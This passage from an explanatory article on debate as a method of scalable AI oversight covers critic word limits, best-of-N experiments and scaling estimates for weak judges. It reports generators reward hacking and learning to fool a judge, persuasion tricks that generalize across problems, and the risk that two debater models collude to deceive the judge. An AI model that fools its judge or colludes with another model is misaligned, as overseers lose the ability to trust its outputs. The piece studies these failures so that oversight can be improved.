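The team can accept some of this because it discards the critic after training and keeps only the generator's first answer. It compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and says the critic can even lie if the generator ends up correct. Unlike jurors, who need an objection they can understand, the user of a trained model never sees one and benefits only if the model has learned to give answers that withstand objections.

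Still, the word limit makes subtle errors harder to explain. A critic can point out an arithmetic mistake in 20 words, but a subtle error may need a definition, an example and an explanation of why it changes the answer. In the harassment case, 150 words would be enough to say that the study had no control group, and perhaps to add the example of the cold remedy, but might not be enough to explain a confound, which jurors find harder. The limit therefore most restricts objections to the flaws that a judge is least likely to notice alone. The DeepMind team acknowledges the problem and hopes that better rules or stronger judges will allow longer objections.

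### Whether a more skilled critic helps

Debate could improve training just because the judge hears an objection, even if the critic does not improve. To separate the effect of hearing an objection from the effect of a better critic, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection in place of training, which takes more compute. For each of 28 programming, proof and puzzle questions, a model wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. The group could then strengthen either side by favouring the solutions or critiques that did best with the judge.

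Choosing solutions by the judge's opinion alone sometimes lowered accuracy, which is reward hacking on a small scale. Adding a critic reduced the problem, but choosing the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made no significant difference to accuracy. The DeepMind team concluded the opposite after preliminary runs in which a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic, or was worse.

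The two findings may be compatible. A generator that trains for many steps can learn to get past a fixed critic, so the critic has to improve too. Selecting from 50 existing solutions gives the generator no chance to learn this. The Arcadia researchers similarly suggest that a better critic may matter only once the generator has begun to exploit the ordinary one. Their sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit.

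In another DeepMind experiment, a critic could recognise errors but had trouble convincing the judge of them, a problem that may hold skilled critics back. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well when the team rewarded it for matching the answer key. It improved only slowly when the team instead rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. The team suspects that the judge was too stubborn or too inconsistent to learn from. Similarly, in the mock jury experiments, experts could identify a flaw and jurors still failed to use it.

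Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, also found that the judge's ability mattered more than the debaters'. They had many language models serve as judges and debaters, and compared the models' success with their general ability. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at defeating the judge, so greater debater skill made the judge neither more nor less likely to reach the truth.

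That is reassuring only if judges improve along with debaters. From trends like these, Engels and colleagues estimated that debate would let a weaker system successfully oversee one rated 400 Elo points higher in general ability 51.7% of the time. None of the other three kinds of oversight they modelled exceeded 14%. The estimate for debate fell further as the gap grew.

### Questions without an answer key

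Mathematics suits these experiments because researchers can tell when a judge has been fooled. Debate would be most useful on questions where they can't, such as whether code will be easy to maintain or whether a line of research is promising. Nobody has yet shown that the DeepMind result holds for such questions, and there are reasons to expect a smaller benefit.

A judge can work through a disputed step in mathematics, and this judge could solve two thirds of the problems unaided. On a question of taste or interpretation, a judge has less to check and must rely more on how convincing each side sounds. Liu and colleagues found that people judging detective stories were susceptible to rhetorical styles even though each story had a definite culprit.

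Tricks may also carry over to new problems more easily than knowledge does. When the DeepMind team trained on a fifth of the problems, the generator's ability to convince the judge generalized better than its mathematical skill. This is probably because the judge has much the same weakness on every question, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. A model that learned to fool the judge on a few questions might therefore fool it on many others.

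The mathematics experiment may have made debate look worse than it is, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still end in the right number. After accepting an objection, the judge might still have had to solve the problem itself. With a research argument or expert testimony, the critic may only have to show that the conclusion doesn't follow.

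The word limit would be harder to set without an answer key. The DeepMind team had one, so they could see that accuracy collapsed when the critic wrote freely and that limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Without a key, researchers would see only which side won. A critic that won nearly every time would look suspicious, but one that won half the time could be catching real errors or inventing plausible ones. The team suggests using a more powerful AI model as a stand-in for the answer key. This would reveal tricks that fool only the weaker judge, but not those that fool both models.

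Human judges could provide another check, since debate helped them more reliably than it helped AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. But training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, and a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. People would have to spend their time auditing samples and revising the rules, so most rewards would still come from AI judges, for which the evidence that debate helps is weaker.

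More skilled debaters could also stop competing with each other. Debate gives useful rewards only if both sides are trying to win, and the DeepMind team warns that two models with a shared aim of their own could cooperate to fool the judge. It proposes starting with models that don't yet do this and rewarding them so that they would gain nothing by cooperating at any step. The experiments on mathematics did not test whether that would work with models capable enough to plan beyond the current debate.
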